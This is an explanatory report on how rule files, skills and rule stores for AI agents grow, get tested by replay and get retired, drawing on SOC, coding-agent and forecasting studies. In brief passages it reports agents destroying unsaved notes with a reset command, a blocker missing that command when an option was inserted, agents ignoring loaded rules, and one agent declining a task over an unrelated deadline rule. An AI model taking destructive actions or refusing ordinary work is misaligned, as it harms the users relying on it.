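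Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct matches, $n$ is the number of matches, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% level. Two correct matches out of two give a lower bound of 0.34, and 95 out of 100 give 0.89. RuleChef uses the bound only to choose between conflicting rules, so it didn't stop the quantity rule from firing when no other rule conflicted with it. A person fixed that by explaining in one sentence of feedback that number/number patterns are case numbers, and the score rose to 35.6. The same bound would suit an error rule with only two matches, both correct.

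### Agents that read analysts' past verdicts

Past cases can also inform a decision without anyone turning them into a new rule. In August 2026, Elastic described how its SOC uses LLM agents to investigate alerts. At first, the agents looked only at the alert and related logs, and their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. Analysts found the agents' long summaries so unreliable that they stopped reading them.

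Now, before the agents reach a verdict, software retrieves the cases that analysts closed in the past 30 days for the same detection rule. One agent looks for patterns in the analysts' verdicts and notes, including cases where the AI was wrong. A second agent investigates the alert, and a third writes the summary. Agreement rose to 92% with the same underlying model.

The agents also received the rule's investigation guide, in which its author explains how to check an alert, and personnel data such as whether the user had just joined the company or was about to leave. Elastic doesn't report the effect of each addition separately. The guides alone could account for much of the improvement, since they contain knowledge about the organisation that alerts often lack.

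The 92% has the same weakness as the accuracy of the parcel audits. Elastic gives the example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts. An agent that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts on 96% of those alerts and miss the other two. Elastic doesn't say how often its agents recognise a real attack, which would be a more useful figure.

This comparison is also live, so a bad change to the agents' instructions reaches analysts before anyone can measure it. A SOC with Elastic's records could avoid that by running the new instructions on closed cases first. It would have to hide each replayed case's verdict from the agents and let them consult only cases that analysts had closed before that one. Otherwise, the agents could look up the answer.

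### New kinds of case and mistakes in the old ones

A replay covers only situations that have already occurred. When Zha and colleagues ran their Python program on the 139 separate cases, it was 74.1% accurate, while approving every case would have been 77.0% accurate. Disputes about inadequate cushioning made up 10.8% of these cases but only 1.6% of the 993 used to develop the program.

The written rules also included a useful rule that nobody had added to the program, which was to reject an appeal if an earlier audit had settled the point and the appellant offered no new evidence. It would have changed the results by less than two points on the 993 cases and about six on the 139. A team that judges a rule by its average effect on common cases can easily overlook one that matters when the mix of cases changes.

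Switching models can also make an old replay result obsolete, so a rule store's owner may need to replay the cases before the switch. On the 139 cases, the first version of the written rules raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 50.4% to 73.2%. The same rules lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 82.7% to 74.1%, apparently because it followed them even where its own judgement was better.

Replays are harder to set up for an error rule than for a detection rule, which needs only the stored log records. An agent's actions change what happens next, so testing an error rule about expense claims means rerunning the whole task in a safe copy of the finance system. If no such copy exists, the owner may have to test the rule on live decisions, for example with a withholding test.

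A rule also scores better in a replay if it repeats errors in the old answers. Zha and colleagues attribute about 40% of the errors that the refined written rules still made to cases where the correct answer was unclear. A patch for one of these errors may only copy one auditor's opinion.

The auditors also saw the system's recommendation before they decided. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, so the recommendation itself may have caused some of the agreement. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat about using such decisions to measure accuracy. Elastic has a similar problem because it later added a button that marks the AI's verdict as correct, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. A verdict marked correct in haste becomes part of the 30-day history, which the agents are instructed to treat as the truth.

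As people review fewer cases, there are fewer independent answers to learn from. Elastic has decided to let AI close 12% of its cases without an analyst. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could eventually skip human review, but their data are evidence against relying on the program's confidence. On the 139 cases, it was highly confident in 95 decisions, and 23 of those (24%) were wrong, almost the same as the overall error rate of 26%.

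An LLM judge could label the cases that nobody reviews, but its mistakes would also enter the replay. Zha and colleagues recommend a study in which auditors decide some cases without seeing the system's answer. Doing this regularly with a small random sample would give a team a set of answers that its own system had not influenced.

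## Rule files kept by coding agents in live projects

Many tools that run coding agents load a text file of standing instructions at the start of each session. When an agent makes a mistake, somebody adds a line to the file so that agents don't repeat the mistake in later sessions. Three projects described in 2026 kept records of what went into their files and whether the mistakes came back.

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe the rule file of a Microsoft team that works on more than 35 connected services. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) spent six weeks studying a personal repository for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three agent tools edited every day. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Zhang, 2026) follows a "software factory" through six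 related repositories over 20 days. The factory is a set of scripts that agents use to turn written specifications into tested code.

| | Microsoft team | Personal repository | Software factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes a rule | the engineer who received the review comment | mostly the owner | an agent |
| Who approves it | the team | the owner | nobody at first, but a human decides whether to copy it to other projects |
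| How it reaches the agent | loaded in every session | one file loaded in every session, others opened when needed | agents must read the whole list before starting work |
| How it can leave | a more specific rule absorbs an overlapping one | no routine, but one clean-up by hand | agents can't remove rules, and the list only grows |

In practice, approval was looser than the table suggests. Changes to the Microsoft team's file require a pull request that colleagues review. But the version history held only two revisions, and the rest of the growth was local, so colleagues can't have reviewed every new rule separately. In the factory, a human also decides on proposals to change the scripts. Of 88 proposals, the human had applied 36 and rejected none, and the other 52 were still open.

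### Growth without removal

The Microsoft team's file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks. In principle, an accepted review comment becomes a rule if the engineer thinks the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere. In practice, the 18 rules had more varied sources: human reviewers prompted 7, automatic review tools 4, production errors 3, and the team's own analysis 4. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty consider growth a strength, and one of their design principles is that rules are "added and refined but not removed."

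After the main file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limits its size. The file shrank to 1,435 words, but rules moved into other files that agents open on demand. The total rule text peaked at 17,366 words. A manual clean-up then cut it by 32%, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through 1,867 repositories and found that, on average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it, much as with Sigma's exclusions. About two thirds of deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of the file at once. The files then grew again, as commercial detection rule sets did after their purges.

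Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction, and only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason. Deleting an instruction without knowing its reason is risky, because instructions can back each other up just as detection rules can. In a simulation, LLMs maintained instructions for meeting hidden requirements. The LLMs that couldn't leave comments ended up with about three times as many instructions as the reference set, compared with only 1.4% more for those that could record and reread their reasons. Each group met 44% of the requirements.

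Giving a reviewer the power to delete rules doesn't ensure that any get deleted. In *Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026), an LLM proposed rule changes after every ten coding tasks, and the same model, in a separate role, decided whether to admit them. It admitted 55 of 89 proposals, none of which was a deletion. The system was supposed to merge or delete rules once those for a stage of the work reached 3,000 tokens, but the largest set reached only 820. On 120 held-out tasks, agents succeeded in 56 of 240 runs with the learned rules and 62 of 240 with the original rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

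### Two rules that contradicted each other

A file that only grows will eventually contain rules that conflict. The Microsoft team found one such pair, about releasing resources in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Rule 1 required the agent to release every disposable resource automatically when the code finished with it. An HttpClient, the object a program uses to send web requests, is such a resource. But if the program gets its client from a shared factory, the factory manages the client's lifetime, and rule 8 prohibited the calling code from disposing of it.

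The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed rule 1. Adding an exclusion to a detection rule is the same kind of repair, but here the correct scope was a fact about .NET that anyone could look up. The file's automatic validation checks for missing sections and badly formed entries, so it would not have found the conflict.

Rule 8 dates from a review in which somebody caught the agent disposing of a factory-made client. Following rule 1 would have produced this mistake, and rule 1 was already in the file if the team numbered the rules in the order it adopted them. The agent may therefore have made the mistake by following rule 1. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty don't discuss this possibility, but it is a good reason to check whether an existing rule caused a mistake before writing a new one.

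### No recurrences in 74 exposures

The team's main evidence that its rules work is that none of nine types of mistake recurred after the team added a rule for each. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty counted the sessions that followed each rule. The counts ranged from 6 to 10 and totaled 74 exposures.

Suppose that every exposure was an independent chance to repeat a mistake, always with the same probability $r$. The chance of no recurrences is then $(1-r)^{74}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

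$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/74} \approx 0.04.$$

The data would then rule out a recurrence rate much above 4%, which is respectable for a small study, but the assumptions are too generous. There were only 11 sessions, so the same session can count up to nine times. The exposure counts also include every session after a rule went in, regardless of what the agent did in it. Only four of the 11 sessions were for writing code, and an agent investigating an outage may have no reason to create an HttpClient.

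*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 25% of later code changes to the files a rule was about needed the rule (95% confidence interval 14% to 40%). As a rough guide, if the same share applied to the Microsoft sessions, about 18 of the 74 exposures would have been real chances for an error to recur, and the upper bound on the recurrence rate would rise to about 15%. For each of the oldest rules, the bound would be 26% even if all ten later sessions had tested it.

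Even tasks chosen to test a rule may rarely give it a chance to help. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) tested 12 changes to an agent's instructions and tools on tasks chosen because they contained the problem each change addressed. In five of the 13 experiments, the agent hardly ever ran into the problem without the change. For example, an outdated data file made certain software tests fail, but an agent that didn't run those tests never noticed.

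Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they also had no control group of sessions without the rules, and they propose running agents with and without the rules on the same stream of tasks. A control group matters because if an agent without any rule made a mistake in 1% of exposures, it would still have a 48% chance of making none in 74 (0.99⁷⁴).

### Replaying mistakes without their fixes

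Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made a small comparison of how one project responded to its failures. The project's policy was to turn every mistake that could plausibly recur into a written rule or an executable check, and to log the reason. Of 118 recorded failures, 23 led to a written rule and 38 to code. In the other 57, somebody only corrected the document or record that was wrong.

It is hard to tell from the log alone which fixes worked. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and not in 8, while the outcome of the other 71 was unknown, usually because the fix was less than a week old. Comparing 39 with 8 would understate how often the fixes worked, because a recurrence can show up within a day, but a failure had to be absent for at least seven days to count as gone.

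A monthly LLM audit also compared the repository's documents with its files and history. In a test, a single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 statements known to be out of date, and at least 93% of its findings were correct. Such an audit can find a rule that names a deleted file, but it can't show whether an accurate rule still changes what the agent does.

For that, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each. One copy was as it stood just before the fix, and the other had only the fix added. Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy:

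| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old counts in the documents after adding an instruction file | check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed | written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em dash in a cover letter | check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destroyed unsaved notes with a reset command | check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
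| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | written rule | declined the task | declined the task |

These results don't show how many rules had lost their purpose, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi doesn't give an estimate. Only the test about reversed decisions removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. That rule may be unnecessary, but three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. In the cover-letter test, both copies still contained a written ban on em dashes. In the reset test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block. The original failures occurred with other models, so Sonnet 5.5 may never have needed some of these fixes.

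The older Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the time-estimate task. It overestimated in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it. The rule seems to have been useless here for a different reason, since the model still had the problem and the rule didn't fix it.

Sonnet 5.5 declined that task because of an unrelated rule in one instruction file, which was to put off inessential work near a deadline. The agent read the current date from the computer's clock, which made the deadlines in the old copy look imminent. Anyone who replays old tasks should therefore restore the date as well as the files. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so repeating them more often and after every change of model would be affordable. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that each rule record the model it was written for and a date for retesting it.

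### Rules that became executable checks

The checks in the personal repository were ordinary programs. Seventeen ran before each commit and could reject it. They compared the counts in the documents with the files on disk, looked for em dashes in letters, and limited the size of the main rule file. Another program inspected each command before the agent ran it and blocked destructive ones, such as the reset command.

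In one replay, the older model Sonnet 5 drafted a letter with an em dash despite the written ban. The check rejected the letter, and the agent removed the dash. This event is more informative than weeks without a recurrence because it shows that the written rule failed to prevent the mistake and that the check caught it.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM rewrites each of a coding agent's instructions as a standalone statement and generates Python code to check it. Software then runs the checks while the agent works. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, this raised compliance with the instructions from 67.0% to 88.3%.

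A check works much like a detection rule and fails in the same ways, through false alarms and misses. The program that blocked destructive commands also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one, and it missed the reset command when the agent put an option between the command's words. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a field report from a small calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents, describes a check that searches for earlier work before an agent may write a new research document. Only about one in eight alarms from the business's checks on writing was justified, a rate the business knowingly accepts.

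Some rules are also much easier to check than others. The Microsoft team bans an operator that suppresses warnings about missing values. A program can search the code for that operator, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether an agent had taken account of the latest relevant log entry.

### Five recurrences among 104 rules

Zhang's software factory had the most rules of the three projects. After a failure, an agent records the symptom, the cause and a rule. The agents wrote 104 different rules this way, and the human operator made 123 copies of them in other repositories. Five of the 104 failures happened again in the repository where an agent had written the rule, and none happened again in a repository that had only a copy.

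This is weak evidence that rules transfer well. A recurrence counts only if an agent or the operator wrote it down, and people tend to copy rules that have already proved useful. Two repositories also held 70 of the 123 copies, and their recorded histories were only three and five days long, which left little time for anything to go wrong.

Zhang also looked at whether each rule, as first written, named a mechanical check such as a command or a test. Of the 104 rules, 55 (53%) did. All five recurrences involved these rules rather than the 49 that consisted only of prose. Naming a check doesn't guarantee that anything runs it, so this is not a comparison between enforced and unenforced rules.

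Even if the checks had run, the comparison would be misleading if people write checks for the most frequent failures. Suppose that, on average, a check reduces one kind of failure from ten occurrences to one, and a prose rule reduces another from one occurrence to half of one. The check appears twice as bad, although it prevents nine failures and the prose rule prevents half of one. The recorded recurrences included trouble with the Windows command line and a stalled test, which Zhang describes as frequent problems. This fits the explanation, but five cases are too few to confirm it.

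Zhang also lists ten defects in the factory's own checks, the scripts and prompts that decide whether a task has passed. One check accepted a test's identifier even if it appeared only in a comment. The factory's test suite found none of the ten defects, while a second agent brought in to test the factory independently found eight.

### Two explanations for no recurrence

In all three projects, it is hard to tell why a mistake never returns. The rule may have prevented it, or the agent may no longer make that mistake even without the rule. A written rule that works produces no alert to show which explanation is right.

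Zhang's model shows how complete the ambiguity is. Let $m$ be the average number of times a failure would occur without the rule, and $d$ the share of those that the rule prevents. The chance of seeing no recurrence is

$$e^{-(1-d)m}.$$

A rule might prevent 95% of a failure that would otherwise occur four times on average. The chance of seeing no recurrence is then 82%. The chance is the same for a useless rule against a failure that would occur only 0.2 times on average. A team therefore can't tell from a clean record which kind of rule it has, but deleting the first kind would bring back about four failures.

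Takase added a correction to its report for this reason. It had counted what stopped agents from redoing settled research. A human had caught 14 of 19 cases, automatic checks had caught 5, and written rules had caught none. But the 19 cases came from a search for messages in which the human corrected an agent, and a written rule that worked would have left no such message to find.

Comparing behaviour with and without a rule can separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues found 55 rules that made no detectable difference for at least half of the models they tested. The models usually did the right thing without 27 of these rules, and they ignored the other 28. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether the 27 can be removed and rewriting the 28.

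### Three kinds of failure when a mistake returns

A recurrence is easier to investigate than a clean record, but only if the log shows what the agent had in front of it. The usual response is to write another rule, which helps only if there was no suitable rule before:

| Failure | What the log shows | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| No rule existed | nothing in the store covered the situation | write a rule, or widen an existing one |
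| A rule existed but was not retrieved | the rule was in the store but not in the model's context | change its trigger or description, or always load it |
| A rule was present but not followed | the rule was in the context, and the agent acted against it | reword it, or turn it into a check |

AI agents reviewed about 4,000 conversations at Takase's business and classified roughly 1,900 failures that had been caught. In about 91% of them, the relevant rule and its explanation were already in the model's context, and no more than 3% happened because no rule was loaded. The exact split is uncertain because AI agents assigned the labels. The agents at this business also load their documents at the start of every session, so retrieval failures should be rare there.

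They are more likely if the agent has to decide whether to open a rule, a distinction that *Cortex* (2026) also draws. Many tools store instructions as "skills", files that the agent opens if a short description seems relevant. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured both steps on one set of tasks:

| Model | Runs in which it opened a skill | Of those, runs in which it followed the skill |
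|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% |

Rewording the skills' descriptions might help Qwen3-32B open the skills more often, but it would do little for Qwen3-235B, which opens them and then ignores them. The final result doesn't show whether an agent ignored a skill or never opened it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can finish a task without ever opening the relevant skill, so an auditor needs the record of the run.

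The record should include the text the model received as well as the file's name. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, two agents opened the skill in almost 90% of runs, but the software displayed only the beginning and end of long files. The relevant rule appeared in only about 70% of those reads. With only a log of opened files, a reviewer would have wrongly counted the rest as cases where the agent saw the rule and ignored it.

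Sometimes the agent reads the right file, but the file is incomplete. Treude and Baltes gave agents a list of tests that were already failing in a project, to save them from checking whether they had caused the failures. The list named two tests and described any other failure as new. The agents encountered other old failures and did the extra checking anyway. On an unrelated task, four of five agents with this kind of list did the extra checking, compared with none of five without it. In an audit, this problem belongs with the missing rules because the list omitted failures that the agents encountered.

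Even a complete log may not show whether the agent followed a rule. Of the 48 rules that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' system had learned by the end, 31 were instructions to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the finished code. To measure compliance, they planted two rules that do leave a trace. Agents followed the rule requiring a comment in each changed file 65% of the time, and the rule requiring a note in every changed function only 16% of the time. The researchers recommend favouring rules whose effect is visible in the code. A rule to run a named test before submitting would also be easier to audit than a rule to verify the change, because the command appears in the log.

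## Retiring rules while keeping their evidence

An agent can follow a rule and still get a wrong answer because the rule is bad. One run rarely proves that, so somebody has to keep a record of how each rule performs until a pattern emerges. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that does this for share-price forecasts. Its agent learns rules from its own errors, and an LLM logs whether each rule helped. Rules with bad records go out of use but stay on file.

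Every share-price forecast can be checked within days without human labelling, but a pattern that worked one year may fail the next. Keeping every rule fills the rule store with stale and contradictory advice. If failed rules are deleted, though, the system has to learn them again when the old conditions return.

### The critic, the proposer and the curator

The forecasting agent is Qwen3-VL-235B, a model that can read images. It looks at a chart of one share's prices over 20 days and predicts the next five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the other three jobs, on batches of about 16 forecasts:

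1. **Critic.** After the five days have passed, the critic compares the agent's reasoning with the rules to its reasoning without them. It judges which rules helped, which hurt and under what conditions.
2. **Proposer.** The proposer adds these verdicts to each rule's log. It never edits an existing rule. If no rule covers an error, it writes one, with a trigger that the agent can see in the chart and a correction.
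3. **Curator.** The curator reads all the logs together and retires rules whose evidence is consistently negative. It also writes short strategies that tell the agent which rules take priority, how to resolve conflicts and when to apply no rule.

If $B_k$ is the $k$-th batch of forecasts, and $L$, $\Xi$ and $S$ are the rules, logs and strategies, one round of the loop is

$$\begin{aligned}
E_k &= \text{Critic}(B_k, L_{k-1}, S_{k-1})\\
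\Xi_k, P_k &= \text{Proposer}(E_k, L_{k-1}, \Xi_{k-1})\\
L_k, S_k &= \text{Curator}(L_{k-1}, S_{k-1}, \Xi_k, P_k)
\end{aligned}$$

where $E_k$ stands for the critic's verdicts and $P_k$ for the newly proposed rules. Each $\Xi_k$ contains everything in $\Xi_{k-1}$, including the logs of retired rules.

Most rule stores have no equivalent of the critic, an LLM that reads the agent's reasoning both with and without the rules. Its verdict is still only one LLM's reading of two texts, which may differ by chance.

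Share prices also add a lot of chance. A rule that is right 55% of the time would be valuable in this market, but it has a 26% chance of being wrong at least five times in eight forecasts. A rule that is right only 45% of the time has the same chance of being right at least five times. The learning phase apparently covered about eight batches, or some 130 forecasts, which means many rules can have had only a few verdicts each. The curator will retire some good rules by mistake, which is a strong reason to make retirement reversible.

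### Why a rewritten rule needs a new record

Here is an invented log of the kind that such a system could keep:

```
Rule 20      retired after batch 6, replaced by rule 21
Text         After three falling days on heavy trading,
             predict a rise.
Origin       written after forecast 14 was wrong
Helped       forecasts 33, 47, 58      price near its 20-day low
Hurt         forecast 61               price near its 20-day low
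             forecasts 29, 40, 52, 66  price well above the low
```

The idea helped three times and hurt five times, but four of the five failures happened when the price was well above its low. A narrower rule that applies only near the low might work. Without the recorded conditions, the totals would be a reason to drop the idea.

A rule narrowed by that condition needs a new number, an empty log and a reference to rule 20. If the curator instead added the condition to rule 20 and kept its totals, the new text would start with five failures, four of which it could not have caused. Resetting the totals would erase the evidence for the change. Counting only the four forecasts that fit the new condition would give three successes out of four, but that record is too favorable because the same forecasts suggested the condition.

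Cui and colleagues' system does roughly this. During learning, the curator retired rules 005 and 007, and rule 013 took their place. The proposer used the logs of the two failures to help avoid the same faults in the new rule.

Other systems lose this evidence. In ExpeL, the votes on a rule stop being valid evidence once the model edits the rule's text. Another system that Cui and colleagues reviewed merges similar lessons and loses track of which runs each came from. A third keeps a confidence score for each belief, but if a score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, nobody can find out which events caused the fall.

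### Results on five shares in 2017

The system learned from the prices of Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft shares from 2013 to 2016. Cui and colleagues then tested it on 2017, with five runs for each method:

| Rules in the agent's context | Direction predicted correctly | Average return per trade | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% ± 2.2 | 0.16% | 34.5% |
| All rules, uncurated | 46.3% ± 2.9 | −0.08% | 35.2% |
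| Scored and rewritten in place | 51.1% ± 1.8 | 0.14% | 24.4% |
| Full loop with logs, retirement and strategies | 56.5% ± 1.0 | 0.33% | 13.0% |

The agent performed worse with uncurated rules than with no rules. Scoring and rewriting the rules brought accuracy back to about the no-rules level, and only the full loop raised it further. Cui and colleagues report that the curator retired some rules that the agent had cited often. Wide support didn't guarantee that IBM's pagination rule was a good rule either.

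The comparison can't show which part of the loop mattered. The last row adds logs, retirement and strategies together, and no version retires rules but discards their logs. The researchers also fixed the rules and strategies before the test year, 2017, so no retired rule could return during it. This leaves untested the main argument for keeping old evidence, which is that conditions recur.

The 56.5% accuracy should also be compared with a simple baseline, which Cui and colleagues don't report. They acknowledge that prices mostly rose during the test. If these shares rose in 60% of the five-day periods, an agent that always predicted a rise would be right 60% of the time. The better returns and smaller losses suggest that the agent did more than predict a rise every time, but the accuracy figure alone can't show this.

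The small spread between runs is not much reassurance either, because all five runs cover the same year. A year has about 50 separate five-day periods, or 250 across five shares. Even if all 250 were independent, a score of 56.5% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The shares of large technology companies tend to rise and fall together, so the real margin is wider. Testing all the methods on the same weeks removes some of this uncertainty. Still, results from one market and one year cannot show how much a good rule store would gain elsewhere, though they are enough to show that a bad one can do harm.

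### Human-written and self-written skills

Cui and colleagues support their view with a larger benchmark of skills, the instruction files that agents open on demand. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields. Skills that people had written and reviewed raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. When the agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, the pass rate fell by 1.3 points.

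Cui and colleagues go too far in inferring that the quality of curation drives the gains, because the two groups of skills had different authors as well as different amounts of checking. The agents also wrote their skills before attempting the task, so those skills were not lessons from mistakes. To isolate the effect of curation, the researchers would have to test one set of self-written skills before and after someone prunes it.

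The 16.2 points may also be an overestimate, because skills from an ordinary library would seldom fit their tasks as closely as these do. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, points out that contributors wrote each skill together with its task. One skill for comparing hedge-fund holdings includes a script for exactly the two quarters used in the task.

In the current version, with 87 tasks and newer models, human-written skills add 16.6 points to the pass rate. Self-written skills now lower the pass rates of three agents by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined a few runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with two of the agents, the agent never looked at the skills, so their content can't explain the results of those runs. In another case, the agent spent time writing the skill that it needed for the task.

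Sometimes the content was the problem. For a 3D-scan task, an agent wrote in a skill that the measurements were in millimetres and added a script to convert them. A new session used the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. Even this example is not entirely clear, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

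A skill can still do harm after human review. The reviewed skills raised the average pass rate on one intrusion-detection task from zero to 81.5%, but lowered it on 13 of the 87 tasks. On one of those 13, which involves Suricata, the rate fell 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with two or three (10.1 points compared with 19.0).

Later studies mostly agree that self-written skills help little. In financial tasks, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports that curated skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528, while self-written ones raised it only to 0.371. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit either, with one version of the skills helping in 20 cases and hurting in 19.

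*Learning by Doing* (2026) is an exception. Its system automatically builds skills from records of runs whose results it has verified. On a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, GPT-6 Luna's pass rate at low effort rose from 50.3% to 72.8%. So a skill can be useful without a human author. Building skills from verified runs may matter more than who writes them, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

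### A store with room for only 20 rules

A simple way to keep a store small is to cap the number of rules, as some versions of ExpeL do. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the rules in one of these versions. The model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 873 engineering questions grouped by subject and could keep up to 20 rules. The researchers tested it on 96 other questions at nine points along the way.

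One of these asked how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe. The early practice questions were mostly about heat and thermodynamics, and the later ones were about electrical engineering and communications:

| Practice questions completed | Heat-related rules in the store | Answer to the steam question |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 5 | right |
| 194 | 6 | wrong |
| 291 | 4 | right |
| 388 | 3 | right |
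| 485 | 1 | right |
| 582 | 0 | wrong |
| 679 | 0 | wrong |
| 776 | 0 | wrong |
| 873 | 0 | wrong |

By the end, rules on subjects such as torque and signal processing had taken all 20 places. The old solved problems that the system also retrieved remained relevant to the steam question throughout, so Dong and colleagues blame the lost rules. The system replaced old rules with newer ones without estimating whether the old ones would be useful again. The 2014 Zeus rule would probably not have survived in such a store.

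The table is persuasive, but it covers a single question that the researchers picked to illustrate the problem. The model also gave a wrong answer when it had the most heat rules. The heat rules that Dong and colleagues quote as examples are general advice, such as calculating heat from the change in enthalpy, and don't contain the figures for steam that the model later got wrong. Putting the lost rules back and asking the question again would be a much better test.

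Across all 96 questions, the accuracy of this version of ExpeL rose early, then fell to 54.2%, compared with 50.0% without memory. A version that attempted each practice question only once had the same limit of 20 rules, but its accuracy tended to improve and ended at 58.3%. A cap can discard useful rules without always lowering overall accuracy.

The more basic mistake is to use one limit for both the rules in the model's context and the rules in storage. The model can read only so much text, so there is good reason to limit the rules in its context. Storage is cheap, so there is little reason to delete the others. A system could keep every heat rule on file and choose 20 for each question, in line with Dong and colleagues' recommendation to filter a larger permanent store. The heat rules would then still be available when the subject changes back.

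### Wrong deletions and wrong retentions

Deleting an item seems more reasonable when it has been marked as outdated. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested how accurate those marks need to be. In the main test, an agent receives about ten short statements and a question. For example, a person says they live in Boston and later says they have moved to Austin, and the question is where they live now. One method deletes statements marked as outdated unless the question is about the past. The comparison method keeps every statement and ignores the marks.

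With perfect marks, deletion raised the accuracy of three models by 18.6 to 23.0 points. Vinayaka then replaced each mark with a wrong one half the time, and deletion lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points. A second set of runs with GPT-4o-mini shows the change in smaller steps. It also includes a method that keeps every statement but shows the model the marks:

| Marks that were right | Needed facts deleted | Effect of deleting marked items | Effect of keeping them with their marks |
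|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points |
| 89% | 5% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | 9% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | 17% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | 26% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | 28% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

In the last column, no facts were missing, but wrong marks led the model to wrong answers. This suggests that keeping everything with a warning attached is not a safe compromise. For a rule store, it is an argument for moving a doubtful rule out of the model's context instead of leaving it there with a note that it may be outdated.

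Vinayaka also tested the two kinds of error separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. When 20% of the relevant marks were wrong, filtering still gained 18.0 points if the errors kept outdated statements, but only 4.7 if they deleted current ones. At 40%, filtering gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second. The difference between the two kinds of error was statistically clear at both levels. An agent that sees both Boston and Austin can still work out which is current, but it can't find the answer if Austin is missing.

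These errors were artificial. A more natural one occurred in a test on a published benchmark, when an LLM grouped unrelated facts as if they were versions of the same fact. The system then deleted all but the newest fact in each group, and accuracy on questions that required two facts fell by 5 points. After Vinayaka improved the grouping instructions, deletion raised accuracy by 14 points. However, Vinayaka had developed those instructions on the same questions, and a later test on new questions was inconclusive, with a gain of 3 points (95% confidence interval −1 to 8). An LLM that merges error rules could make the same mistake with two rules that have similar wording but apply to different situations.

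A modest safeguard is to delete only where deletion has improved accuracy on cases with known answers. Vinayaka used half of the questions to decide whether to delete at each level of error, then tested those decisions on the other half. This approach scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. It is a replay test of the deletion policy and has the usual limits of such tests.

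### Why the costs may differ for error rules

Vinayaka's experiments tested stored facts, so the unequal harms may not carry over to error rules. A model can't answer the question without the fact about Austin, but its own judgement is often good enough when an error rule is missing, as Wang and colleagues found.

Wrongly keeping an error rule can also be worse than wrongly keeping a fact. An outdated address is usually stored beside the newer one, but a harmful rule may be the only advice on its subject. In the share-price test, keeping every rule lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.9 points compared with having none. The safer choice therefore depends on the rule. It is probably safer to keep a rule that prevents duplicate payments, but removal may be safer for a vague rule that makes an agent doubt correct readings.

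A reviewer can make the trade-off explicit. Let $q$ be the chance that the rule is still needed, $D$ the cost of wrongly removing it and $K$ the cost of wrongly keeping it. Removal has the lower expected cost if

$$q < \frac{K}{K + D}.$$

If wrongly removing a rule does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the reviewer should remove it only if the chance that it is needed is below 25%. These numbers will be rough guesses, but the calculation shows why retiring a rule is better than deleting it. A team can restore a retired rule when the mistake returns, so wrong removal does less harm. If the two harms are then equal, the threshold rises to 50%, and the team can remove more rules.

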